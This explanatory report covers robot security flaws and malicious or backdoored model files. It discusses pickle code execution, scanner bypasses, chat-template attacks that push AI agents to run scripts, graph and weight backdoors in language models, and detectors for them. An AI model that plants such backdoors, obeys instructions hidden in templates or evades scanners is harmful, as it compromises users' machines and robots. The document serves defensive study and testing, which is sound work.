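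In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the best-known Unitree flaws, which let an attacker in Bluetooth range take over two of the company's robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes their warning that an infected robot could find and compromise others without human help. The flaws were in the Bluetooth channel that gives the robot its Wi-Fi password. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* explains that the channel did not filter what users sent and that every unit used the same built-in encryption key, so anyone who extracted the key from one robot could use it on all the others.

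Accounts of Unitree's response differ. According to Red Hot Cyber, the researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025 and the company stopped replying in July. PC Gamer quotes a complaint that Unitree showed "no meaningful engagement", but also a statement from Makris that he and Finisterre were working with the company on the problem. Unitree later said it had completed most of the fixes and would release updates, according to iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*.

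The entry for *CVE-2025-35027* from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware 1.4.4 for the two humanoids. Xakep reports that the 2026 G1 EDU flaws affect firmware starting with version 1.4.5. If the older entry also covers the G1 EDU, an owner who updated to avoid the first flaw may have installed firmware with the later ones. A CVE lookup would not have shown the later flaws until August 2026.

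### What the G1 sends to outside servers

The security company Alias Robotics, whose AI agent found 38 flaws in three consumer robots, also studied the data that the G1 transmits. In a 2025 paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the robot opened encrypted connections to two outside servers within five seconds of starting up and then sent a report every 300 seconds. To read the reports, they recorded the data as it entered the robot's encryption software.

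*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer study from the company, places the servers in China. The reports covered the robot's physical state, operating status and surroundings. One of the connected programs also handled software updates and incoming commands.

The evidence on sound and video is weaker. The researchers found that the microphones continuously fed a channel inside the robot, with no sign to the user, and that the robot had software for streaming camera images to a cloud service. They did not confirm that any audio or video left the robot. The shorter paper acknowledges this and argues only that someone could use these channels for surveillance. The longer one goes much further, describing the G1 as part of a class of "mobile surveillance systems" that operate without the user's awareness or consent. The captured traffic shows regular status reports to servers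 in China, which may be enough to rule the robot out for some sites, but it does not show covert filming.

A buyer could measure the robot's outgoing traffic for a few days without breaking any encryption. This should reveal a constant video stream, which produces far more data than a short report every five minutes, but it would not rule out a camera feed that someone switches on remotely once a month.

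### Deliberate backdoor or leftover support function?

Intent is most disputed for the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. It came with a program that connected to CloudSail, a commercial remote-access service, through a tunnel designed to bypass the barriers that normally block outside connections to a private network. According to CyberInsider, Makris and Finisterre found the program by reverse engineering the firmware and examining the robot directly, and all three versions of the Go1, priced from $2,500 to $8,500, had it.

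*CVE-2025-2894* (2025), from AHA!, a group that assigns CVE numbers, describes a tunnel in a Unitree robot dog that let anyone with a valid key control the robot remotely and reach other devices on its network. The robot's documentation did not mention the tunnel, and Unitree gave owners no way to opt out. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* adds that an intruder could watch through the robot's cameras.

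According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree received a Twitter message about a suspected backdoor in December 2023. The researchers published their findings in March 2025, and Unitree cancelled the known key two days later without announcing it. The tunnel program stayed on the robots, and the problem would return if Unitree issued another key, so AHA! advises owners to disable the program. It tentatively rated the flaw 6.1 out of 10 but warned that the consequences for people nearby could be catastrophic.

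AHA! calls the tunnel an undocumented backdoor. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called it intentional, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), but Makris told Axios that it might have been "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree rejected the word "backdoor" and called the problem a vulnerability. It blamed hackers who it said had illegally obtained the management key for a third-party service. The company also says no later robot series has used this tunnel, iTiger reports.

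This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "backdoor". The tunnel was hidden and gave key holders access, so it was a backdoor whatever Unitree intended. Someone set the program to start automatically, so its presence was not a coding error. Its purpose is harder to establish, because the demonstration showed only what a key holder could do with a Go1. CloudSail is mainly used to control hard-to-reach equipment remotely, and the Go1 also had a trivial standard password. These facts suggest carelessness more than espionage, but the tunnel remained usable for 15 months after the first warning.

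Yarbo's robotic lawnmowers weigh over 200 pounds and carry blades. In 2026, Makris found that they all had the same administrator password and that he could control the whole active fleet, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. Yarbo at first defended this access as a deliberate design decision that helped it solve customers' problems. Journalists at The Verge confirmed the findings, partly by visiting owners whom Makris had located through their mowers.

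Yarbo then changed its position. Co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann conceded that the "core technical findings are accurate", according to Fox News, and the company blamed past design choices and old support tools. It disabled the diagnostic tunnels, reset the passwords and gave each device separate credentials, but at first it kept a form of manufacturer access, TechRadar reports. In *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, Hollister writes that the company later promised to remove that access completely and let customers decide whether to install it.

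TechSpot reports that Yarbo's firmware updates restored the mower's default password and remote-access files even if the owner had removed them, so an owner would need to check the mower again after each update. A support function with a legitimate purpose can be as dangerous as a malicious one, since an intruder who obtains the password gets the same control as the support team.

### Robots from other makers

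Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reported one critical and two high-severity flaws in October 2025. A second INCIBE notice with the same title (2026) reported three more high-severity flaws the following July, in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app. Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio helped discover both sets of flaws.

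The most serious of the 2026 flaws, scored at 8.7, was a missing login. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page, watch its cameras, steer it or send an emergency stop, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Another flaw let a modified app join a live session without the operator noticing, and the last let an attacker on the local network lock the operator out. INCIBE's notice listed no fix for any of them.

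Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found a more conventional flaw in PolyScope 5, the operating system for Universal Robots' arms, which work alongside people in factories. PolyScope 5 passed outside input to system commands without making it safe first, so an attacker who could reach one of the robot's network services could take over the controller without a password. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports that the flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Mens coordinated the disclosure through CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and Universal Robots released a patch in version 5.25.1. At the time, CISA had received no reports of attacks using the flaw. An attack works only if the service is switched on and reachable, so the risk depends partly on how the factory has set up its network.

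### Which routine checks would have caught these flaws?

A CVE lookup could not have caught any of these flaws before they were disclosed, but it is useful now. For example, it should alert a factory that still runs PolyScope 5.24. Before disclosure, other methods had a reasonable chance of catching many of the flaws, though a real scanner might have missed one or buried it among false alarms.

| Case | Routine check most likely to catch it | What the check would probably miss |
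|---|---|---|
| G1 EDU, 2026 | Static analysis, for the file-handling flaw and the memory error | The missing ownership check in the cloud |
| Go2, 2026 | Review of DDS permissions | The route through the phone app |
| Unitree Bluetooth flaws, 2025 | Firmware search for built-in keys, or fuzzing of the Bluetooth setup | Whether the attack spreads between robots |
| G1 data transmission, 2025 | Traffic observation | The encrypted contents |
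| Go1 tunnel, 2025 | Firmware search or traffic observation | Who holds a valid key |
| Yarbo mower, 2026 | Firmware search for built-in passwords | Their return after an update |
| Vision 60, 2026 | Network discovery, for the page without a login | The takeover of a live session |
| PolyScope 5, 2026 | Static analysis | Whether the customer's network exposes the service |

The Go1's tunnel would have been easy to find but somewhat harder to recognise as a problem. It used CloudSail, a legitimate product that a malware scanner wouldn't normally flag. The tunnel was suspicious because Unitree's documentation didn't mention it. A tester could catch such cases by listing every program that starts with the robot and every outside address the robot contacts, then asking the maker to explain each one.

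No scan of the robot could find the cloud flaw in the G1 case, because the faulty check ran on Unitree's servers. To find that kind of mistake, a tester needs two robots registered to different accounts and has to try to control one from the other's account. Testing a maker's servers generally requires the maker's permission, so a buyer may have to ask for the results of the maker's own tests.

### Counts of exposed robots and unfixed flaws

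The 2018 internet scans for the first version of ROS are now mainly of historical interest because they could find only machines that accepted connections from unknown computers. Many newer robots connect out to their maker's cloud, so a scan of internet addresses can miss them even if anyone with the right credentials can control them.

Some more recent counts therefore come from inside those clouds. In February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal used AI tools to build his own remote control for a DJI Romo robot vacuum. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that he accidentally gained access to about 6,700 of them around the world, including their live video and floor plans. DJI's servers had not properly limited which vacuums each user could reach. DJI said it was already working on a fix and released updates, but some problems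 remained at the time, including access to video without a PIN.

A researcher who goes by tokay0 found a similar fault in Shark's vacuums. Someone with the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. Over 24 hours, he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in that region, and about 674,000 of them gave a reply linked to the command feature. He tested the attack on two vacuums he had bought and, as Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses, did not take over 674,000. That figure only suggests how many might have been within reach. His records show the flaw as patched on 20 July 2026. SharkNinja, the maker, changed its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything.

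The newest figures on unfixed flaws come from a database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, built with help from the security firm VicOne. The first analysis used data up to 16 November 2026. Of 255 records specifically about robots, 167 (65.5%) described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could have serious physical effects, but this is not a count of proven attacks.

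These percentages describe published flaws, not robots in use, and a single record may cover one discontinued model or a hundred thousand vacuums. A flaw with no confirmed fix may still have been fixed, since makers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, as Unitree did when it cancelled the Go1 key. A confirmed patch protects only the robots whose owners install it.

### What a few products can say about robots in general

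A buyer can't tell from these cases what share of robots have serious flaws, or whether Unitree's are worse than a competitor's. Researchers don't pick robots at random. A Go1 cost as little as $2,500, while few independent researchers can afford a large industrial robot to experiment on. Makris, Finisterre and Laflamme also returned to Unitree several times, so its long list of flaws partly reflects the attention it has received. In addition, researchers who find no flaws have little to publish.

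These examinations are better evidence about the kinds of mistakes robot makers make. Shared passwords or keys turned up in a mower and in humanoids. Unitree's servers failed to check who owned a machine, and servers at DJI and SharkNinja gave out too much access. Missing authentication affected both a hobbyist robot dog and a military one. Most of these mistakes aren't specific to robots, and they recur across companies with little in common, so a tester has good reason to look for them in a robot that nobody has examined.

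These cases provide almost no evidence about how often robots contain poisoned models, because the researchers were not looking for them. But an intruder who exploits a software flaw to gain administrator rights on a robot's computer can generally replace any model file stored there, and an earlier scan of the weights would not cover the replacement.

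## How are model files scanned for malicious code?

An intruder who replaces a robot's model file can make the model behave badly and, with some file formats, can also run a program on the robot's computer. The program is hidden in the model file, starts as soon as the robot's software loads the model, and has the same rights as that software. The intruder doesn't need to know anything about neural networks to do this, and the model may work normally afterwards.

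### Why loading a model can run a program

Most of the malicious models that researchers have found use pickle, the Python format behind the LeRobot flaw. A trained model is a collection of Python objects, including tables of weights and descriptions of layers. To save the model, Python writes a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. To load it, a small interpreter carries out the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the newest item first.

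Most pickle instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) singles out three kinds that matter for security. An import fetches a function or other object by name from a Python library. An invocation calls a function with values from the stack. An alteration changes an existing object, which may lie outside the model. Legitimate models need these instructions because PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, rebuilds its tables of weights by calling its own functions. But pickle doesn't restrict which functions a file can call, so a file can also call one that runs operating-system commands.

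Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025, *PickleBall*) found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public source of models. Qin and colleagues later found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. The later study covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and many older models remain in use, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that pickle use has fallen steeply. The pickle files in that study included some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

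### A toy file in the scanner

Suppose a pickle file for the warehouse robot contains two weights and a harmless extra. Its instructions are:

1. Import the function `print` from Python's built-in library.
2. Put the text "hello" on the stack.
3. Call the function with that text.
4. Discard the result.
5. Put the list [0.2, 0.5] on the stack.
6. Stop, and return the top item.

Whoever loads the file gets the two weights and sees "hello" on the screen. The returned weights show no sign that a function ran.

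PyTorch normally packs the instructions into a ZIP archive, so a static scanner first opens the archive and looks for the pickle data inside. It then reads the instructions without running them, notes every import, which here is only `print`, and compares the imports with its lists. In a sample report from the open-source scanner PickleScan, reproduced by Socket, the import is `eval`, a function that runs any text as Python code. The report counts one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous import.

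The result for the toy file depends on the method. A scanner with a list of forbidden functions passes the file unless `print` is on the list. A scanner with a list of permitted functions flags it, because rebuilding the model's weights doesn't require `print`. A tester who runs the file in isolation sees it print a line of text and do nothing harmful. Converting the file to a format that holds only numbers keeps the two weights and drops the call to `print`.

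### Forbidden calls and permitted calls

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan combines the two. PyTorch's restricted loader, called "weights-only", blocks any call that isn't on its permitted list. PickleBall, from Kellas and colleagues, works similarly but derives a separate list for each model library from the library's source code.

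Kellas and colleagues tested several tools on 252 clean and 84 malicious models. Qin and colleagues used 959 clean and 92 malicious files, some of them from the earlier collection, so the two tests are not fully independent.

| Tool | Method | Test by | Clean files flagged or blocked | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden calls | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
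| ModelScan | Forbidden calls | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Permitted calls | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Permitted calls | Kellas and colleagues | 37.7% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Permitted calls, by library | Kellas and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |
| ModelTracer | Tracing | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 47.6% |
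| DITTO | Simulated loading and a language model | Qin and colleagues | 0.7% | 0% |

The rates from Qin and colleagues exclude files that a scanner could not process. ModelScan failed to process about a fifth of the files, so its real coverage is worse than it appears in the table.

A list of forbidden functions can never be complete. ModelScan missed nine malicious models in the test by Kellas and colleagues. Five of them used functions that weren't on its list, three fetched their harmful part only while loading, and one contained an early end marker that made the scanner stop reading.

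Permitted lists catch more attacks but also block many legitimate models. The weights-only loader loaded none of the 63 YOLO models in the test, and PickleBall loaded 19. YOLO models find objects in camera images, so a robot could well use one. When a loader rejects a legitimate model, the easy solution is to switch off the protection, and Kellas and colleagues found that the maintainers of one language-processing library had done so. Fickling flags nearly every legitimate model because its default list permits little beyond a few built-in Python types. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes changes that adapt the tool to AI models, so a different configuration might do better.

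A scanner often can't judge a file just by the names of the functions it imports. Many YOLO models import `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO uses it to find an ordinary part of the model. DITTO therefore simulates the loading process without carrying out the risky calls, extracts the steps that involve them and asks a language model whether those steps look like a normal part of rebuilding the model. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged about seven of the 959 clean ones, taking an average of 4.2 seconds per file.

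These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Qin and colleagues built both the tool and the benchmark. DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

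### Running the file in isolation

In tracing, the tester loads the model on an isolated machine and records what it does, which avoids having to interpret names. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents a tracer called ModelShield. It loads the model in a separate process, gives it an artificial input, such as a random image, and records its system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start programs or use the network. Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of them. ModelShield links each call to the loading or inference step that caused it, then compares the sequence with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

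On the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected, ModelShield raised no false alarms and missed only malicious files whose code did nothing harmful during the test. Half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less. ModelTracer, an older tracer, missed 40 of the 84 malicious models because it looked for only four system calls and ignored harmful file reads and writes.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracer that flags any action outside a list of those a model should need while loading, running or training. This should help with new attacks that don't match any known pattern. The researchers observed no false alarms and no missed attacks in tests that included 77,974 models from Hugging Face, but a missed attack in such a large collection would be hard to notice.

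Tracing records only what happens during the test. Code that waits for a certain date or input may do nothing, and some malware checks whether it is running on a test machine. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a password stealer that looked for virtual machines and isolated test environments. Malicious code in a robot's model could similarly wait until it finds a motor controller, so tracing the model on a copy of the robot's computer would be better than tracing it on an ordinary server.

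### How many public models are malicious?

ModelShield scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public repositories in spring 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 scanned there. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, which suggests that many of the others were tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It had been downloaded 108 times when ModelShield detected it, three days after its upload.

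Ali and Case also ran other scanners on their 41 malicious models. ModelScan detected 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit, another static scanner, 93%. These figures are much worse than those in the table, probably because many of the 41 were not standard PyTorch files and some scanners could not read them. The comparison also favours ModelShield, because the 41 can't include any malicious model that ModelShield missed.

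By April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). A suspicious issue may be only a function that an attacker could misuse, so not all 51,700 models are confirmed to be malicious.

False alarms are a much bigger problem for a public repository than for a robot maker. Suppose 40 of 100,000 pickle files are malicious. At the rates in the table, PickleScan would flag about 28,700 clean files and DITTO about 700. A robot maker with ten model files would get about three false alarms from PickleScan, and an engineer could inspect those by hand. The robot maker can therefore use a stricter scanner than Hugging Face can.

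### Scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs several scanners on the models it hosts. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a malware scanner checks every file each time a user changes a repository. The site also lists the imports in each pickle file so users can check them before downloading, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. Hugging Face also uses scanners from Protect AI and the software security company JFrog, and in October 2025 it announced the addition of VirusTotal, a general malware-scanning service. Each file's label reflects the most severe result from any scanner.

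Digregorio and colleagues tested this system in 2025 with six flaws they had discovered in Keras, a framework for building models, and Skops, a tool for saving them. Each flaw let a file run code when loaded. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded a demonstration of each flaw several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and never finished checking a fourth. It labelled the other two "Safe" because they were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. It also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a component that can hold arbitrary code.

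The word "Safe" is misleading for a file that no scanner could read. It may also affect people's decisions, since 39 of 53 practitioners in a survey by the same researchers said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a site with built-in scanners.

More recent data show gaps and false alarms for pickle files too. Qin and colleagues identified 9,544 pickle files in popular new repositories, and 685 of these had no valid scan result. Hugging Face had labelled another 2,998 "caution", which leaves the decision to the user. It had labelled 21 "unsafe", but the researchers checked these by hand and found no malicious behaviour.

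### Flaws in the scanners themselves

Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the scanner PickleScan. JFrog, which sells a competing product, disclosed three in December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* gives each a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The flaws let an attacker hide malicious code by changing how a file was named, packaged or written. PickleScan's developers had fixed them in version 0.0.31 in September, about ten weeks after JFrog reported them, according to The Hacker News (2025). Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* reports four other flaws, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53875* (2026) describes another way to bypass versions before 1.0.3.

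Running several scanners may not solve this problem. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) describes a single reading error that affected PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online pickle scanners.

Many of these flaws arise because the scanner and the framework that loads the model read the file differently, so the scanner can miss instructions that the framework will carry out. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven files that exploit such differences, and none of the scanners could process any of them. A tester can at least see this kind of failure and reject the file. ModelScan did worse on two other files, in which an earlier instruction changed the meaning of a later import. It completed the scan and reported no problem. DITTO avoids some of these differences by letting the framework find the pickle data in the file.

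### Converting to a format that holds only numbers

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, stores a model's weights and has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file gives an attacker no built-in way to run code. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has passed independent security audits. The program that reads the file could still have a flaw, but it is much simpler than the pickle interpreter.

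If a model is available only in pickle, it makes sense to convert it on an isolated machine, because conversion requires reading the original file. The tester should then delete the original. Model publishers often keep the pickle version next to the new one for compatibility, and a program may load the wrong file. Developers who adapt a language model published in safetensors sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings. Converting the model also doesn't remove other uses of pickle in a robot's software, such as the one that exposed LeRobot's server.

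Model formats that replace pickle can still be unsafe if they can describe code. Keras and Skops store a model's structure as JSON, a text format for data, but their loading programs turn that text back into Python objects and functions. Digregorio and colleagues exploited mistakes in this step. Google's security team told them that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code, because "models are code".

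Safetensors avoids this by leaving the model's structure out of the file. The robot's software has to get the structure elsewhere, usually from Python code. The risk is much smaller if that code comes from a trusted library, but if it comes from the same unknown source as the weights, the tester still has to check an untrusted program.

### Code and settings beside the weights

Custom loading code needs the same review as any other program on the robot. In May 2026, attackers copied the description of a real OpenAI model into a Hugging Face repository and told users to start the model with an included script. On Windows, the script downloaded the password stealer described earlier, an attack that a scan of the weights alone would have missed. The Hacker News reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number.

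Some model libraries can also download and run a repository's code automatically. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines settings that allow this, such as `trust_remote_code`. A tester can search the robot's software for these settings and switch them off, or keep a reviewed copy of the code so that later changes to the repository don't affect the robot.

Configuration files set a model's options, but they can also point to a website or another repository from which the loader fetches code. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) presents ConfigScan, a scanner for these files. In 1,000 samples, it identified two malicious files and cleared the other 998, which were false alarms from a rule-based scan. The rule-based scan had apparently flagged every sample, so it was no help in choosing which files to inspect.

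A chat template converts a conversation into the text that a language model receives. Chat templates matter for robots that use one to interpret typed instructions or plan tasks. In GGUF, a common format for running language models on local computers, the template is in the same file as the weights and loads automatically. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that an attacker can change the template with ordinary editing tools, without access to the model's training.

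Attackers used this method in November 2026. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), security specialist Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In two of them, which belonged to one campaign, a hidden instruction in the template made the model begin each answer with a command. A user who ran the command started malware that the attackers had attached to the end of the model file. In the other three, attackers used the template to try to make AI agents download and run a script themselves. This second kind of attack could affect a robot whose language model can run commands, even if no one copies a command.

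According to 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, the first campaign's files were clean until the attackers altered the template, after people had begun downloading them. A scan of the first version would have been correct but out of date after the update. Düzgün released a free tool, GGUF Radar, that checks templates and looks for hidden programs without running the model. Safetensors would have prevented the attackers from appending malware to the file, but models in that format also use chat templates, usually from a separate file.

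### Malicious behaviour in the computation graph

Some formats store a model's computation graph, the list of operations it performs and the connections between them. One risk is that an operation may affect the computer itself. TensorFlow, another framework for building models, has legitimate operations for reading files and using the network, and an attacker can put them in a model. Nabeel and Starov (2026), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, warn that the scanners on public repositories miss some of this abuse. A tester can list the operations in the graph and question any that the model has no obvious need for, such as opening a file in a model that recognises boxes. Tracing should also reveal such an operation if it runs during the test.

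Second, the graph may contain a backdoor that changes only the model's output. *ShadowLogic* (2025) shows how added conditional logic can replace the normal output when a trigger appears. The added operations can be purely arithmetic, so a scanner that looks for file access or network connections won't detect them. *ShadowLogic* uses ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, and notes that the documentation for ONNX's standard runtime describes no built-in check for altered graphs.

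The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that an attacker can add such logic when the model is exported from its original framework. Reviewing the original source code would not reveal it, so the tester has to inspect the exported file that the robot will run. One way is to export the model again from reviewed code and compare the two graphs. Optimisation during export can cause harmless differences, so the tester would have to explain each one. A signature on the file can reveal changes made after it was signed, but not logic that was already there.

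A safetensors file contains no graph, so this kind of backdoor has to be in the code that defines the model. If the warehouse robot loads its weights from a safetensors file and its model structure from reviewed code, loading the model should not run an attacker's code. But the weights could still make the arm drop a box whenever a particular sticker comes into view. A file scanner can't detect this because every value in the file is a valid number.

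## Can tampering be detected from the weights, or by comparison with a clean model?

A tester who has the model file can look for a backdoor, such as the one triggered by a sticker, by checking the weights for statistical irregularities or by comparing the model with a known clean one. Statistical detectors have scored up to 100% on the kinds of backdoor they were trained to find, but their scores can fall sharply when the base model or adapter size is different. If the tester has a clean model, a comparison can show what changed and sometimes what the change does.

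### A detector for LoRA adapters

Weight analysis reduces each weight matrix to a few statistics, such as the overall size of its values. The tester calculates these statistics for a collection of clean and poisoned models and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then score a new model, but it can learn only the differences present in its training collection.

LoRA adapters suit this method because the adapter file contains only the change to the base model. For each matrix it changes, the adapter stores two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is the update, Δ*W* = *BA*. The adapter's rank, *r*, is the largest number of independent patterns that the update can contain. Each pattern responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds to the layer's output along one direction. Its singular value, σ, measures its strength.

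Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, published a detector of this kind in February 2026. It examines one attention layer, the part of a language model that determines how much each word draws on the words before it. The layer has four matrices (query, key, value and output), and the detector calculates five statistics for the update to each:

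- the largest singular value, σ<sub>1</sub>
- the overall size of the update, called the Frobenius norm: √(Σσ<sub>j</sub>²)
- the share of the strongest pattern: *E* = σ<sub>1</sub> / Σσ<sub>j</sub>
- the entropy, *H* = −Σπ<sub>j</sub> ln π<sub>j</sub>, where π<sub>j</sub> = σ<sub>j</sub> / Σσ<sub>j</sub>
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high if a few entries are far larger than the rest

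Suppose one update has singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and another has 4, 3 and 3. The strongest pattern has a share of 0.8 in the first update and 0.4 in the second. The entropy is about 0.64 in the first and 1.09 in the second, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three patterns. The researchers expected poisoned adapters to resemble the first update more, because a simple rule that links a trigger to a response needs few patterns.

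The four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression multiplies each by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three small language models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model to train the detector and set its threshold, then tested it on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. None of the three detectors made an error in this test.

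However, the test adapters differed from the training adapters only in the random seeds used to make them. The poisoned ones used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, and the clean ones came from four of the eight tasks in the training collection. The 100% result therefore shows that the detector recognises fresh copies of two backdoors it has already seen. Even with test adapters this similar, finding no false alarms among 50 clean ones is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%.

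Other results in the same paper suggest that the detector would need retraining for new cases. The most useful statistic differed between models. Kurtosis alone nearly separated clean from poisoned Llama adapters, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.979, but reached only 0.786 for Gemma. Separability also varied by layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.79 in layer 21, which the detector uses, and 0.07 in layer 9. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They acknowledge that an informed attacker could try to spread the malicious change more evenly, but they did not test this.

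### The same idea on other adapters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) reports a different signature. Lelle trained adapters that make a small Qwen model sort prompts into attacks and harmless requests. The poisoned adapters labelled an attack as harmless if it began with a certain citation. Of the 19 statistics Lelle tried, the best measured how much the size of the update varied across the 196 matrices each adapter changes. It perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones.

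The margin between clean and poisoned adapters was narrow. In units of 10<sup>−4</sup>, the clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052, and the lowest poisoned one scored 1.062. The gap of 0.010 is smaller than the spread among the four clean adapters, so a fifth could easily have been misclassified as poisoned. With only four clean adapters, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 50%.

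Lelle also found that several measures of how strongly an update concentrates in a few patterns performed close to chance, with ROC-AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle concludes that backdoors do not concentrate in this way, which contradicts the reasoning behind the February detector. That conclusion seems too strong, because entropy, another measure of concentration, reached 0.917 in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation after the attention step.

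This backdoor may have acted mainly through the feed-forward layers. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced some of its intermediate results with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the results of one type of feed-forward matrix cut the attack success rate from 73% to as little as 3%, while replacing those of the attention layers' value matrices never cut it below 47%. This is one experiment on one pair of adapters, but it suggests that a detector limited to attention matrices may miss the more important changes.

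Lelle's statistic did not transfer well. On a larger Qwen model with 7 billion weights, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the amount of poison did. On a small Llama model it fell to 0.56, although other measures of size perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones in that test of six. The right threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Testers can easily correct this by setting a threshold for each rank, since an adapter's settings file states its rank. The failure on the 7-billion-weight model has no simple fix, but Lelle's other detector, which runs the adapter on a set of test prompts, still worked there with its original threshold.

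### Small edits to a full model

When an attacker edits the weights of a complete model, no adapter file isolates the change, and ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal it. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) measured the side effects of 18 such edits to three small language models. The trigger made the edited models misclassify positive reviews as negative 99.2% of the time, but their average score on seven multiple-choice tests changed by 0.07 percentage points. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.43%. The largest average change was a fall of 1.69 points on a mathematics test with a strict answer format.

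Simple weight statistics changed just as little. In some models, the norm of the edited matrix changed by 0.29% to 0.54%. In another, the edit changed only 6,144 of 1.24 billion weights, which would barely affect an average over the whole model.

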